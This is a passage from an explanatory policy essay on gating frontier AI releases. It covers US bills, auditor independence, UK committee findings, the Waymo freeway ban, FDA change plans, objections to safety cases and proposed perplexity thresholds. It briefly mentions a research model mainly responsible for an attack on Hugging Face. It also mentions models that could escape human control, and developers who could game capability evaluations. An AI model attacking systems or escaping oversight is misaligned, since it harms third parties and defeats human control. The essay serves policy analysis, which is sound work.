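Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

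The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, so the act would cover research models like the one mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

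The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed the act in January 2027. The draft has one Republican backer, making it the only one of the three with support from both parties.

A compulsory evaluation may not bind developers if the evaluator is short of time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, must evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. Suppose CAISI had two teams that each needed six weeks per model, and five developers each released a model every two months.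 CAISI could evaluate about 17 of the 30 models released each year, and the other 13 would reach the public before it had finished testing them.

Lawmakers could reverse the default, so that developers cannot deploy a model until its evaluation is finished. A slow regulator would then delay deployment, which gives developers a reason to lobby for its budget but also to press it for quick approvals. A sensible compromise might be to allow deployment at the deadline without a finished evaluation only for models that stay below a stated capability threshold.

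### Who checks the company's evidence

While Congress debates, the federal government relies on a voluntary agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

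An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, and the company has a reason to look for a lenient one. Approaching auditors in turn is like testing versions of an agent until one passes. If ten auditors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, the company again has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass it.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal for legislation, would require frontier developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. The proposal would also bar financial ties between evaluators and developers, require a risk report at least every six months, and give the government authority to block risky models. Assigning evaluators is an improvement on the White House accord,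 and the companies could adopt it before any law requires it.

States may also regulate the auditors. By September the Californian legislature had passed two bills, one to designate qualified assessment organisations and another to require AI auditors to register and meet independence rules. Both were awaiting the governor's decision. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for both bills. He also called for compulsory national safety rules for only the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and acknowledged that these laboratories largely set their own rules for now.

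Some critics distrust any scheme that the leading companies design. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why Anthropic, which is winning that race, should set its pace. The companies' self-interest is a reason to check their proposals for gaps, particularly in who appoints the auditor and who can overrule the company. It doesn't show that the proposals are wrong. In this case, Anthropic has asked for a power that the government could use against it.

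### The UK committee and the power to stop

The UK has plenty of expertise in testing AI but no law specific to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation to test their models. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, warns that cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when public evaluators and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

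The committee identified ten gaps and called for action on each. Three of them match the parts of a deployment gate. The UK has no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds, it does not require evidence of safety before release, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment. Closing only one of these gaps would achieve little. Without a threshold, a minister with the power to halt a model would have to argue during an emergency about how much risk is acceptable, and a company required to provide evidence of safety could not know how much was enough.

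On who should choose the threshold, the committee is clear that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. It also wants controls on training and internal deployment, and stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. It suggests that the UK may need five approaches together:

- targeted rules for known risks
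- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models
- an international convention

A general duty to prevent harm could cover dangers that no specific rule mentions, but it would leave a company unsure what evidence would satisfy a court.

A second parliamentary committee report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to identify risks. It calls for responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In the invented service, the developer could best prevent a fault in the model, while the operator could best prevent a fault in the spending program. A contract that makes the operator pay for both would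 give the developer little reason to fix the model.

### Withdrawing permission from a system with a good record

California's restriction on Waymo's driverless taxis shows how a regulator can withdraw part of a permission. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

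The safety record can be sound and the ban still reasonable, because an average over all driving reveals little about a rare situation. Suppose human drivers would have had 270 injury crashes over those miles. With 82% fewer, Waymo's cars would have had about 49. Now suppose that 1 mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway closure, and that the cars crash there 100 times as often as people do. That would add about 3 crashes, and the overall reduction would still be about 81%. Most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025.

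The crash record also leaves out events that hurt nobody. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed could kill several road workers, so regulators can treat a near miss as evidence without waiting for a death. Cars that run the same software are also likely to repeat the same mistake, while one careless human driver doesn't make other drivers careless.

But the ban will lead to more injuries if passengers switch to human drivers on freeways and Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there too. A regulator should therefore limit a ban to the conditions in which the system failed, as California did, and tell the company what evidence it would need to get the ban lifted. For Waymo, that might be a large number of simulated and staged closures in which its cars never wrongly enter the closed area.

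The hypothetical operator could design its own permission this way. If the agent began to mishandle refunds for customers with two accounts, the operator could send those customers to human staff and leave the agent running for everyone else. This works only if the operator can reliably recognise the affected cases.

### Approving updates in advance

A regulator that demands a new approval for every change can delay repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve or clear many medical devices before sale, including some that contain AI models their makers want to keep improving. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA asked in its December 2024 guidance to have three parts.

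1. A description of the changes. The maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for making them. It states how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

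The FDA approves the plan in advance, so the maker can release a new version without another application if the change follows the plan and the version meets the criteria. Changes outside the plan must follow the ordinary rules.

A regulator could give the invented operator a similar plan. It might allow monthly retraining on new kinds of fraud, provided each new version passed a fixed test, but require fresh approval for a higher refund limit or a tool that closes accounts. The plan would also have to account for repeated attempts, since each new version is another chance to pass by luck. With 12 monthly versions instead of one, each would need about 55 million clean tests instead of 30 million to keep the chance of any lucky pass during the year at or below 5%.

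Advance approval of changes suits a refund agent better than a frontier model. A medical device has a stated use, and experts can label scans to check its answers. The developer of a general-purpose model often learns what a new version can do only after training it, so it could not accurately describe the changes beforehand.

### Objections to gating by safety case

All of these schemes assume that someone can judge whether the evidence is good enough. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that anyone can do this for the most capable models. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule requiring a company to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must stop development until it answers them.

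Westover's first objection is that the rule acts too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A model can also be dangerous without being released, because spies could steal it or the methods for making it. Rivals and other countries would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, and a sudden stop would leave little time for negotiation. The rule might also discourage companies from releasing models or running risky tests, which would leave the public knowing less about what AI can do.

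These are good reasons not to put the only gate at public release. A law can add gates and place them earlier, as the SAFE AI Act would by having models tested before internal use. OpenAI's proposal would place a gate even earlier, by requiring safety documents before a training run may continue. A law can also make security a condition of passing. But less evidence is available at an earlier gate, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so moving the gate earlier strengthens Westover's next objection.

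The objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a sufficiently dangerous model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without clear principles while companies pressed them to approve models. Westover expects dangerous development to continue, "but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also let regulators favour one company over another. He adds that the rule could instead halt development for too long, which might let an adversary build powerful AI first.

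In principle, a claim that no one can support should remain unresolved and the model should stay off, so if nobody can make a convincing case, the rule stops every dangerous model. Westover argues that people under pressure will not apply the rule so strictly, and the vague release conditions for OpenAI's Astra model suggest he is right to worry. Fixing limits before testing and having a regulator assign auditors would reduce the pressure, but the science needed to support the claims would still be missing. The objection is much weaker for a narrow service, because the invented operator can count forbidden payments and measure its controls, and an auditor can repeat the count.

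Westover prefers rules that need less judgement. As a stopgap, the government could ban companies from using models less than six months old, or any made after January 2026, for AI research. Or it could cap the computing power used for that research, perhaps at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would secure themselves against foreign states, and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. He would then seek an international ban on AI until people know how to build powerful systems safely. If that failed, he would have the US sabotage China's AI development to gain time. This could provoke retaliation and end the cooperation that a ban depends on.

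A six-month wait is easy to check because an inspector can compare dates. The same is true of Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The inspector would still have to determine what counts as AI research and whether an updated model is a new one. The end of a wait also gives no indication of whether the model is safe. A law could therefore require both a minimum wait and a safety case, so that a model could be used only after the wait had ended and only if the evidence supported using it.

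Amodei proposes such a combination in five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over how fast frontier AI as a whole advances. The first three would strengthen the evidence at a gate, and embedded evaluators could see problems that a company leaves out of its safety case. The other two would apply even if every model passed the gate, which addresses much of the complaint that a gate acts too late.

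The two sides still disagree about how far careful work can reduce the risk. Amodei believes the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Westover thinks the US is far enough ahead of China to slow down, and that the incidents of 2026 already show full-speed development is unsafe. His plan becomes riskier if the US lead is shorter than he believes, while Amodei's becomes riskier if risk assessment improves more slowly than AI.

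### Shared thresholds for the industry

A company that holds back a model when its competitors do not may lose customers to them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers follow shared limits on how capable the most advanced AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

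To compare models, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave each of N actual next pieces of text the probability p, then

perplexity = exp(−(sum of log p) / N)

A model that gave three successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI, and he published OpenAI's own figures even though they help its competitors.

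Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also reflects improvements in training methods, which let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for setting the pace. Perplexity describes the model after its first phase of training. Later training, tools and permissions can make two models with the same perplexity behave very differently, so perplexity, like compute, could at most serve as a first filter.

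The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. According to Constantin, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, since a common limit requires a common measure, but the criticism will be fair if no numerical limit follows.

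Whoever sets the limit will also need outside evaluators to measure the models. Companies now want their models to look as capable as possible, but a limit would give them a reason to make the models look less capable. A developer that knew what kinds of text the test contained could leave them out of training to raise its model's perplexity. The evaluators would therefore have to choose the test text themselves and keep it secret until the model was finished.
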